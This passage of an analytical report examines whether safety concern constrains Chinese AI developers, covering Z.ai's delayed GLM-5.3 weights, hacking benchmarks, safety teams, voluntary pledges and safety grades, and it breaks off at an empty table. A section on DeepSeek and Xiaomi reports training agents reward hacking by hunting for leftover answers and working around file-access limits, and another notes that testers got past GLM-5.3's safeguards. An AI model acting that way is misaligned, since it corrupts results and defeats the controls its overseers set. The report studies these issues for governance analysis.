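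Most leading developers register anyway, because they also run public chatbots. But officials examine the service, including its keyword filters, which don't come with the weights. The downloadable version of a registered model can therefore be less restricted than the version officials tested. Framework 3.0 sets some limits on open models, but 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a longer transcript of Wen's interview, describes them as red lines for downloading and using such models. These limits thus apply more to users than to the developers who decide whether to publish.

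TC260 could raise the score to four without any new law by adding dangerous capabilities, with their own pass marks, to the content-testing standard. The fifth point would need a different approach. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models. It would sort models into three tiers by their capabilities and how far they could spread, with the top tier for those that would pose serious threats if used maliciously. Liao and Zhang did not think open models urgently needed regulation, but they warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. The CAC now says such a jump is under way, at least in hacking.

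## Models withheld, delayed or released with limits

No Chinese rule requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights, so a developer worried about its model has to decide for itself whether to wait. In the clearest case, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks, saying the model had become so good at hacking that it needed further checks.

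### How Z.ai staged the release

In a launch post that Interconnects quotes, Z.ai described a three-stage release. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. Z.ai would then offer wider access and an API, and it would publish the complete weights when it had finished its safety evaluations. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of the launch that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

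Z.ai delayed only the weights of GLM-5.3, and ordinary customers could still use the model with the company's filters in place. Subscribers to its coding service had access from the first day, on plans starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Z.ai announced the open weights on 28 August, two weeks after the launch, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), by the Italian technology company noze, gives 25 August as the publication date. Z.ai may have uploaded the files a few days before announcing them.

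Z.ai did not delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters to the main model's 753 billion. It first offered Flash on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without saying who had made it. When Z.ai confirmed in August that the model was its own, it published the weights immediately. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads, nearly five times as many as the larger model. A cautious company could reasonably treat the two models differently if Flash was much worse at hacking, but the cyber results that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 don't include Flash.

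### What Z.ai and its partners tested

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face reports results on three hacking benchmarks. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in open-source software, and a model passes a task by producing an input that triggers a known bug. ExploitBench uses 41 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each step towards a working attack. ExploitGym has 869 tasks that involve building attacks on ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system.

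| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at triggering known bugs but was well behind them at turning bugs into attacks. It solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, and Z.ai changed only the later stages of training. Z.ai wrote in the model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

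Z.ai ran the tests on its own model, so the small differences in the table mean little. CyberGym scores also depend heavily on how much the tester tells the model about each bug. In *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), noze notes that one older model's success rate rose from about 3% to 17% as it received more information. Z.ai's model card doesn't say which setting it used. The card also attributes the Anthropic scores to Fable 5, whereas Reuters attributes them to Mythos 5, a version of the same model without its cybersecurity safeguards.

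Alongside the benchmarks, Z.ai opened a public register of software flaws. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of critical or high severity. The security companies Clouditera and NSFOCUS had submitted 1,364 and 205 of the findings, respectively, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities had submitted 325 and 212. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) also names Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the organisations that tested the model with Z.ai.

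These numbers measure the results of a joint project more than the abilities of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* credits the finds to Z.ai's GLM models in general, and the specialists who submitted them presumably did some of the work.

The register suggests that two weeks was too short to protect the affected software. As of 18 August, Z.ai and its partners had disclosed only 53 of the flaws. The details of the other 2,383 were still secret under embargo, usually to give the software's maintainers time to prepare a fix. After Z.ai published the weights, anyone could use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws. Security researchers often give maintainers 90 days before disclosing a flaw. Giving them time to fix most of what the model could find would probably have meant delaying the release for months.

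### What changed before the weights came out

Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. The first two protections run on Z.ai's servers, so somebody who downloads the model doesn't get them. The refusals come with the weights, but users can train them away. Z.ai acknowledged in a post on X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published model.

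There is no public evidence of whether or how Z.ai changed the weights during the extra two weeks. Its model card contains no safety results or list of changes. One Hugging Face user complained that GLM-5.3 refuses more requests than GLM-5.2 and words its refusals much like Anthropic's Claude. Z.ai may have trained the model to be more cautious, but it could have done so before 14 August, and a few complaints can't establish that the model refuses more requests. A better test would be to send the same harmful requests to the launch-day model and the downloaded one, although Z.ai's server filters would complicate the comparison.

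The published model was still easy to misuse, whatever Z.ai changed. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, got past its safeguards with simple techniques in most of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so their framing warrants some caution.

The public statements about the evaluation mention only cybersecurity. Z.ai may have checked whether GLM-5.3 could help someone make a pathogen, but it did not give that as a reason for waiting.

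### The security clause in the licence

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which copies the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. The condition applies to companies that sell other businesses direct access to models, either to run or retrain, and that together with their affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 months. These companies must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out.

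The clause would apply to a cloud provider the size of Amazon or Microsoft. It exempts companies that build GLM-5.3 into their own products and those that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere. It does not apply to a small hosting company that removes the model's refusals, and a criminal would ignore it.

Commercial interest explains the clause at least as well as safety does. The largest cloud providers could take the most hosting business from Z.ai, and requiring them to ask permission gives Z.ai a strong position in any negotiation. Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of revenue from companies that host their models. A safety motive is also plausible, since a careless large provider could give dangerous help to many customers, but the largest providers already have staff and systems to deal with abuse. It would be much better evidence of safety concern if Z.ai refused a large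 and willing customer because the customer's safeguards were poor.

### How much the delay counts

Z.ai presented the delay as its own decision. No publicly known restriction would have stopped it from releasing the weights on launch day, and there is no sign that officials asked it to wait. They could have done so privately, and they knew the company well because it had taken part in the commerce ministry's June talks on exporting models.

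Z.ai would probably have taken a few days to publish GLM-5.3's weights even without concern about hacking. It announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June and had still not published the weights the next day, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). *Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 open model with strong coding performance* (Çelebi, 2026) dates their release to 16 June and Interconnects dates it to 22 June, so the gap was three to nine days. For GLM-5.3 it was 11 days by noze's date and 14 by IT之家's. If GLM-5.2 is a fair guide, concern about hacking delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two to 11 days.

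The delay may not have cost Z.ai much money either. For those two weeks Z.ai was charging for access to GLM-5.3 and had no competition from other hosts. It spent staff time on the evaluation, and it probably lost some goodwill among developers who wanted to run the model themselves. Its shares fell nearly 4% on launch day, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, but the analyst quoted in the article was worried about the company's finances, not the delay.

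Publicity is a serious alternative explanation. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls cybersecurity a new selling point for Z.ai, and Interconnects says that benchmark scores directly affect Z.ai's share price. In June, the Chinese security company 360 had also advertised a product as a match for Anthropic's Mythos. Reuters noted that Z.ai's promise of a "responsible process" echoed the language of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos.

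The timetable also suggests that the evaluation was never likely to stop the release. Z.ai announced that it would take about two weeks to finish testing, and it did not publish a result that would have made it wait longer. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but Z.ai released the weights on schedule.

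Safety concern did not stop Z.ai from developing GLM-5.3's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to do this by letting it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA reports the company's own account, that the ability emerged from longer and more varied training in software development. The DeepLearning.AI article reconciles the two accounts by saying that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its ability to exploit them then grew further than the designers had intended.

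Still, Z.ai did more than a publicity campaign required. It brought in outside testers and limited its paying customers' use, which a company with purely commercial motives would have less reason to do. In November it again promised to strengthen a model's safeguards before publishing the weights, this time with GLM-5.4, when the idea was no longer new enough to make headlines.

The short delay may reflect Z.ai's view that a longer one would do more harm than good, rather than indifference to hacking. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source maintainers need these tools as much as large companies do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails prevented American models from helping with the investigation, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

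The limits on GLM-5.3's release were probably a real but minor constraint. Z.ai cited a frontier risk as the reason and restricted some features, but the added delay was short and the company had a lot to gain from announcing it. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair, so a reader who began with a 20% chance that safety concern was constraining Z.ai would end at about 33%.

### Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba

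Moonshot also offered Kimi K3 as a service before publishing its weights in July 2026, but no safety reason for the gap is known.

Moonshot had a better case than Z.ai for releasing its model quickly. American and British government testers examined K3 that month for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The DeepLearning.AI article reports that K3 failed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. A developer that saw such a result could reasonably have decided K3 was not dangerous enough to hold back.

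In late October, Concordia AI's newsletter carried an item headed "Kimi curbs cyber offense". Such a curb would count as a restricted feature, and so as a minor constraint, if it made Moonshot's product less useful to paying customers. It would do less to prevent misuse, because anyone who downloaded K3 in July could still use that copy for an attack.

DeepSeek has also published the weights of its V4 models. In Z.ai's tests, a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, only about a point below GLM-5.3. If that kind of skill was why Z.ai delayed, DeepSeek had almost as good a reason to wait. But on ExploitBench, no model in Z.ai's results scored above 40% except GLM-5.3 and the two American leaders. Z.ai may simply have been the first Chinese developer with an open model good at the later, more dangerous steps of an attack.

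Alibaba's later decision to open Qwen 3.8 supports Webster's view that it kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons. If Alibaba had closed that model because it was dangerous, it would have had at least as much reason to close its more capable successor, unless its safeguards had improved greatly. A change in commercial strategy explains the decision much better. Webster also points out that open Qwen models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, which benefits both Beijing and Alibaba.

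Qwen4-Max is harder to judge. Alibaba removed attack-related training data, which is a better sign of concern than the closed weights because it could make the model worse at legitimate security work, and a company that only wanted to sell cloud services would not need to do it. But it is still a weak sign, because outsiders don't know how much data Alibaba removed or what the model would have scored with it.

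### Signals of tiered control by the state

The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce tiered governance of open weights, but it also lists benefits of openness that officials would want to keep, including a larger market for Chinese AI chips and the spread of Chinese technical standards to developing countries. A government that wants those benefits is unlikely to close most open models, but it could close a few of the most capable ones and still keep nearly all of the benefits.

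So far the idea exists mainly in proposals. GLM-5.3 would be a natural candidate for the top tier in the Tongji University scholars' three-tier proposal. In October the Israeli security company Irregular found that the model could complete some complex simulated cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and other smaller models might belong in a lower tier, but officials would have to test them to find out. Size would be a poor substitute for testing, since K3 is more than three times as large as GLM-5.3 and scored much lower on the attack benchmarks.

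The first draft of a tiered system would show how serious officials were. If the top tier only required a developer to register or publish a risk report, Z.ai could have met the requirement in August without changing its plans. If it required a developer to keep the weights closed until the safeguards passed a test, GLM-5.3 might still be closed. The draft export rules would grant open releases a licence automatically, so they impose no such requirement.

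Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. If the United States restricted the use of Chinese ones, companies such as Z.ai would lose some of the foreign customers who make open releases worthwhile. They might then close their weights for commercial reasons. If Chinese officials were discussing safety tiers at the same time, it would be very hard to tell how much each had contributed to the decision.

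### Cancelled models and longer delays

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have cancelled a model, or held one back for months, on safety grounds. For the period before August 2026, the best evidence is a Concordia AI researcher's statement to Reuters that GLM-5.3's delay was, to his knowledge, the first of its kind, though he was speaking only of delays that a developer had explained in public. Since then, the delays that Z.ai has linked to safety have lasted weeks. American practice has been stricter. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model in that series, it still offered Mythos only to vetted organisations.

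A Chinese developer might well keep a cancellation secret, because admitting that a model was too dangerous to release could attract regulators, alarm investors and help competitors. Cancelling a model after months of expensive training would also be embarrassing. But a large model usually leaves traces before launch, which outsiders could look for.

| Where to look | What would suggest a withheld model | Other explanations |
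|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter and similar services | An anonymous model performs well, then disappears and never gets a name | The developer renamed it or released a better version |
| The CAC's public list of filed services | A service gets a filing number but never launches | The company ran out of money or chips |
| Public code for running models | Programmers add support for a model whose weights never appear | The developer chose to sell access instead |
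| Reports to stock exchanges | A listed company drops a flagship that it had promised | The training run failed |
| Security partners and former staff | Someone describes a test that ended in a refusal to release | The source is mistaken or has a grievance |

Flash would have passed the first check, since Z.ai soon revealed that it had made Ox Alpha. The third check works only for a model with a new design. GLM-5.3 uses the same architecture as GLM-5.2, so programmers could largely reuse existing code, and a cancellation might have left no trace in the code. Stock exchange reports would help with Z.ai, Alibaba and Tencent, which are listed in Hong Kong, but not with DeepSeek or Moonshot.

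The partners in Z.ai's staged release may be the best source. When a developer gives a model to universities and security companies before publishing the weights, dozens of outsiders learn that it exists and roughly what it can do. If the developer then didn't publish the weights, some of these outsiders would notice, and a journalist could ask them why.

If an expected model did not appear, the reason would still be unclear, as it was when DeepSeek's R2 was delayed. A safety explanation would be more convincing if the developer had already finished training the model, had enough chips to serve it, and had seen good scores on ordinary benchmarks. It would be more convincing still if the developer had results from dangerous-capability tests before deciding to hold the model back, and later released a version that did worse on those tests but about as well on everything else.

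## Safety staff, commitments and published frameworks

A developer can hold back a dangerous model only if someone has tested it and someone has the authority to act on the result. Chinese developers have begun to hire people to test models, and many have signed promises to manage severe risks. But none of the six leading developers is known to have published the thresholds at which it would stop, and no safety team at any of them is publicly known to have blocked a launch.

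### What outsiders can count

Outsiders can look for named safety teams, job advertisements, bylines on safety papers, a published framework that sets risk thresholds, and safety-test results in release documents. A developer can produce any of these more easily than it can delay a model, and all of them can mislead.

Team names are the least reliable sign, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* described a new unit at the same level of the company as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Cheng, in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, calls the same unit "AI data and security" and puts the data organisation at around 1,000 people. Its main job is to buy, generate, clean and check training data. Counting it as a safety team would credit ByteDance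 with about 100 times as many safety researchers as the company has advertised for.

Companies that run social platforms also employ content moderators, who may have "safety" in their job titles. They can recognise illegal or politically sensitive material, which helps a company register a chatbot but is very little help in testing whether a model can design a pathogen.

Job advertisements give more detail but can still be ambiguous. ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst*, a post in a data team, is probably closer to content moderation than to testing for dangerous capabilities. Applicants can have degrees in journalism, international relations or regional studies, and the advertisement includes a warning about exposure to harmful content. However, some of the duties sound relevant to frontier risks. The analyst follows developments in AI safety, designs safety evaluations and uses the results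 to improve later models.

Counting authors can overstate or understate a company's safety effort. A long author list may consist mostly of engineers who built the computing system, and a company may have safety researchers who never publish.

Test results depend on what the tester counts as a risk. When CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6% of its reasoning involved sensitive categories. According to ChinAI, they labelled this a new type of "content security risk". CAICT's July 2025 tests of 15 coding models came closer to measuring frontier risks. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". All 15 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), but CAICT's ratings are not evidence of what the developers checked before release.

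A published framework can also mislead, because a company can write down a threshold and still let its managers ignore it.

### Staff at the six leading developers

No leading Chinese developer is known to have published how many of its staff work on frontier risks. The table lists what is publicly known about each developer's safety staff and framework.

| Developer | Safety staff | Published headcount | Published frontier-risk framework |
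|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Alignment and preparedness department, announced October 2026 | None, but 10 vacancies | None known |
| DeepSeek | No named team known; engineers work on reward hacking | None | None |
| Alibaba | Safety work in the Qwen model team and the company's security team | None | None |
| Z.ai | Some safety research built into products; no named team known | None | None |
| Moonshot AI | No named team known | None | None known |
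| Tencent | Security labs, including Xuanwu Lab; no named frontier-risk team known | None | None known |

The only available estimate, from CMLKevin and Sun's *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (2026), is that each of the main Chinese companies has five to 10 people working on alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun don't explain how they reached this figure. They also run a Chinese AI safety community and want to place their own staff inside the labs, which gives them a reason to emphasise a shortage.

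Lab employees reportedly explained the small size of safety teams by saying that project leads want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that people widely regard the downsides of slowing development as too great. This account is second-hand, but it is more useful than the headcount and is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that safety concern constrains Chinese developers. A small team could still matter if its members had the right access, since ten people can run a hacking benchmark and take the result to the chief executive. Even a team of 200 would achieve little if nobody had to listen to it.

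### ByteDance's alignment department

ByteDance's new department is the clearest case of a Chinese company hiring people to work on frontier risks. On 13 October 2026 the Shanghai news outlet The Paper reported on an internal email announcing "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness", a department in Seed, the company's AI research unit. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, the department's work includes making agents safer, preventing risks from models with advanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and addressing unintended behaviour as models become more autonomous. The Paper called it the first department of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab.

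The next day, Seed advertised for 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams and said it would seek independent testing. The computing promise is the most interesting part because chips running safety experiments can't train the next model at the same time. But "comparable" could mean comparable per person, which would be a small commitment for a team this size, and outsiders have no way to check whether Seed keeps the promise.

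The department may be partly a reorganisation of existing teams. According to a DoNews item that the site labels as machine-generated, the department absorbed a Responsible AI team and part of the chat team, and its head reports to the head of Seed. If so, the manager who hears its warnings is also responsible for producing competitive models. None of the reports mentions the department having the power to delay a launch.

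ByteDance also has a commercial reason to invest in safety, because business customers will not give account access to an agent that ignores instructions. Seed's recruitment post described safety and alignment as core capabilities that would determine whether models could be deployed at scale.

ByteDance is willing to accept delays for other reasons. Cheng reports that on 5 August its chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the company would keep developing its own models and should accept falling behind in the short term. The founder, Zhang Yiming, had just ruled out distillation, a cheaper way to catch up. For now the department is a weak sign of constraint. A statement from Liang that the company should accept falling behind for the sake of safety would be much better evidence than 10 vacancies.

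### DeepSeek, Xiaomi and reward hacking

DeepSeek has published nothing comparable about its safety staff, but it has described how its models misbehave in training. Developers train agents by giving them tasks and rewarding success, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model can earn the reward without doing the task properly, perhaps by finding the answers. This is called reward hacking, and training reinforces it if nobody notices.

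*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek's agents practise. Each agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the rest of the company's machines. One unit of the system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. If agents cheated in a new way in only one of every 100,000 sandboxes, engineers would have about 30 cases a day to find.

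In *DeepSeek发新论文！让智能体干活得解决“开工”难题*, Liu (2026) reports that some agents searched the platform's management files for leftover answers. After DeepSeek restricted access, other agents tried to read protected files through unprotected ones by swapping the records of where the files' data was stored. DeepSeek concluded that no single mechanism could prevent all such behaviour. It monitors agents for new tricks, limits what they can reach, and tries to avoid rewarding deception. Engineers can also set network rules for each sandbox, such as allowing downloads from one software library and blocking another.

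This behaviour is relevant to loss of control, since an agent that works around access limits to get a reward could do the same outside training. But DeepSeek would need most of these measures even if it had no interest in frontier risks, because cheating corrupts its training data, makes its test scores meaningless and can damage machines that other projects share. Huang and colleagues cite possible disruption to training and other work as a reason for tighter access control. Their paper is mainly about running sandboxes cheaply and quickly, so its list of more than 100 authors, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, does not show how many people work on safety.

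Other Chinese companies do similar work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the phone and car maker Xiaomi, says that early versions of its model tended to cheat on software repair tasks by finding the fix that human programmers had already published. Xiaomi added training examples in which the model recognises and corrects such a mistake. It also built a "hack agent" to look for leaks in the training environments, and kept repairing the environments until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit.

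CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the MiMo-V2.6 training environments Xiaomi later published still leaked information through Git logs, which record past changes to the code. The hack agent may have missed these leaks, or Xiaomi may have published environments that differed from the ones it had cleaned. Either way, a developer's description of its safeguards is weaker evidence than an outside check.

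Reward-hacking research is good evidence that Chinese developers are studying misaligned behaviour, but very weak evidence that safety concern is constraining development. The evidence would be stronger if a company had stopped a training run or postponed a release because it could not control the reward hacking.

### The Seoul pledge and the Chinese commitments

In May 2024, Zhipu made the strictest promise of any leading Chinese developer by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories. They agreed to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which would be a major constraint on any company that kept the promise.

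That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is linked to CAICT, organised the commitments. According to China Daily, they were highlighted in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. They are voluntary, so they have no effect unless the companies act on them.

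In July 2025 companies restated the commitments at the World AI Conference, this time under CnAISDA. AI Frontiers found that the new version put slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks and on international cooperation. Several important companies, most notably DeepSeek, did not take part.

The reasons for DeepSeek's absence are not known. It may have objected to the additional wording on frontier risks, but the change was small. It may also have wanted to avoid an event aimed partly at foreigners while Chinese officials were reportedly guarding its staff and secrets. Its December 2024 signature still stood, so its absence is only weak evidence that the company had become less concerned about safety.

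AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul commitments. Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline, and no later one is publicly known. Compliance outside China is patchy too. Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, has no full published framework.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 followed the spirit of the pledge in some respects, but the company never said what result would have made it keep the weights closed. If it had published a threshold, outsiders could have used GLM-5.3's scores to check whether Z.ai kept the pledge.

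The December 2024 commitments are harder to check, because there is no known public company-by-company audit. ByteDance's department and Z.ai's staged release are the kind of steps companies would take to meet such commitments, but both came well over a year later, after models' hacking abilities jumped and several accidents with agents were widely reported. Those events explain the timing better than the commitments do.

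### Shanghai AI Lab's framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Chinese companies could use as a model for their own. It sets out how a developer can identify, measure and reduce severe risks.

The framework sets yellow lines as early-warning thresholds and red lines as thresholds for risks that nobody should accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with continued monitoring. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use the model. Above a red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. A company that followed these rules would face no constraint at first, then a minor one, then a major one as its model became more dangerous.

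Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI also used the framework to assess Chinese and foreign models, and found none above a red line. They looked at risks that Chinese testers had seldom studied, such as strategic deception and AI systems doing AI research on their own. AI Frontiers notes that the lab used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. It considers the work a significant step forward, but says China's work on evaluations and safeguards is still much less developed than that in Britain and the United States.

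No commercial Chinese lab is publicly known to have adopted this framework or published one like it. The lab that published the framework faces much less commercial pressure than Alibaba or Z.ai, so its willingness to write down red lines is poor evidence that those companies would stop at one. ByteDance's department plans to build a "comprehensive safety framework", according to Yicai Global, but the company may not publish it. If it does, the most important details will be whether the red lines are measurable and who decides that a model has crossed one.

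The state could also impose the framework on companies, since Shanghai AI Lab's director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. If TC260 adopted the yellow and red lines and the CAC enforced them, companies would have to follow them whether or not they had signed anything.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Three are Chinese, one is French and five are American, counting the American-owned Google DeepMind.

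| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
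| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which Z.ai and four of the American companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert covered the areas they knew best and could weigh the 37 indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score out of 4.3.

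Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than one American company and the only European one. The three failing companies are from three different continents, and the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is larger than the gap between Meta and Z.ai. The index therefore separates three leading companies from the rest more clearly than it separates American companies from Chinese ones. It does not grade ByteDance, Moonshot or Tencent, and it predates GLM-5.3's delay and ByteDance's new department.

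The reviewers credited Z.ai with measures against threats from models it uses internally, and Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. But they found no published framework at any of the three Chinese companies, and criticised them for leaving extreme risks to the government, which they called "complete passivity". They also found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, so an employee who knew that managers had overruled a safety warning might have nowhere to report it.

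### Does the index reward Western-style disclosure?

Critics can object that the index measures how much a company publishes in a Western format. Some indicators do favour companies outside China. For example, the information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company reports to the G7, which China does not belong to, and whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice. The institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety.

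Excluding information sharing would barely change the gap, however. Using the lowest score each letter grade allows, Anthropic leads Z.ai by 1.98 points across all six areas and by 1.92 without information sharing. Excluding it doesn't fully answer the objection, because other areas also rely on published evidence. For example, a company that tests privately for biological risks and publishes nothing can get an F for risk assessment.

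The grades for current harms are a better check because they depend largely on how models perform in outside safety tests. Z.ai and Alibaba both get a C- there, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta. Some of the Chinese companies' overall gap therefore probably comes from disclosing less. But those tests cover many everyday harms, so a C- doesn't show that the companies have checked for frontier risks.

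The institute also tried to correct for the bias by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation and including the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi on the panel. This correction could have raised the Chinese grades too much. The institute says the three companies' ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment, but that environment includes no compulsory test for dangerous capabilities.

Asking companies in any country to publish their thresholds for frontier risks is reasonable, because outsiders can't otherwise check whether they keep a promise to stop. Chinese companies could publish theirs in Chinese, or have a Chinese institution verify them.

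Even good frameworks only partly constrain companies. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approach a red line, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. xAI has also published thresholds, but its procedures don't link crossing one to a decision about release. A Chinese framework without such a link would be a weak sign of constraint, even if it improved the company's grade.

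## Measured safety of released models

Outsiders can test a company's released models, though they can rarely check its promises. If safety concern shapes development, a model's safeguards should improve at least as fast as its ability to do harm. Developers publish little evidence of this, so most of it comes from independent testers and governments. Of the 857 Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis examined, only nine had published safety results by launch day, according to China Economic Review.

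### How Concordia AI's risk monitor works

In late 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

The monitor's capability tests measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, such as exploiting a software flaw or correcting a faulty laboratory procedure. Its safety tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to drop its refusals) and tells the truth. Dishonesty is an early warning sign for loss of control because a model could mislead people about its abilities or intentions.

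Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each domain, then combines the two into a risk index that rises with capability and falls with safety. As a simplified example, suppose the index is capability × (100 − safety) / 100. A model that scores 40 for capability and 50 for safety has an index of 20. If its successor scores 70 for capability and 65 for safety, the index rises to 24.5, even though the safety score is higher. The successor would need a safety score of about 71 to keep the index at 20.

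A rising index therefore doesn't prove that a developer neglected safety, only that its safeguards improved too slowly to offset the new capability.

### From the first report to version 2.0

The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures are weak evidence about the typical Chinese company, because the highest index reached so far can't fall and a single careless developer anywhere in the world can raise it.

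Much of the rise came from greater capability. The top score on one test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological procedures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

Safeguards varied widely between models. On one set of harmful biology requests, only 15% of models refused more than 80%, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On another set, 40% of models refused more than 80%, so how careful a developer looks can depend on which requests the tester chooses. On a test of honesty, four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% of models scored below 50.

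The report also described trends for some model families, which makes it possible to separate Chinese models from American ones.

| Model family | Country | Trend in the risk index |
|---|---|---|
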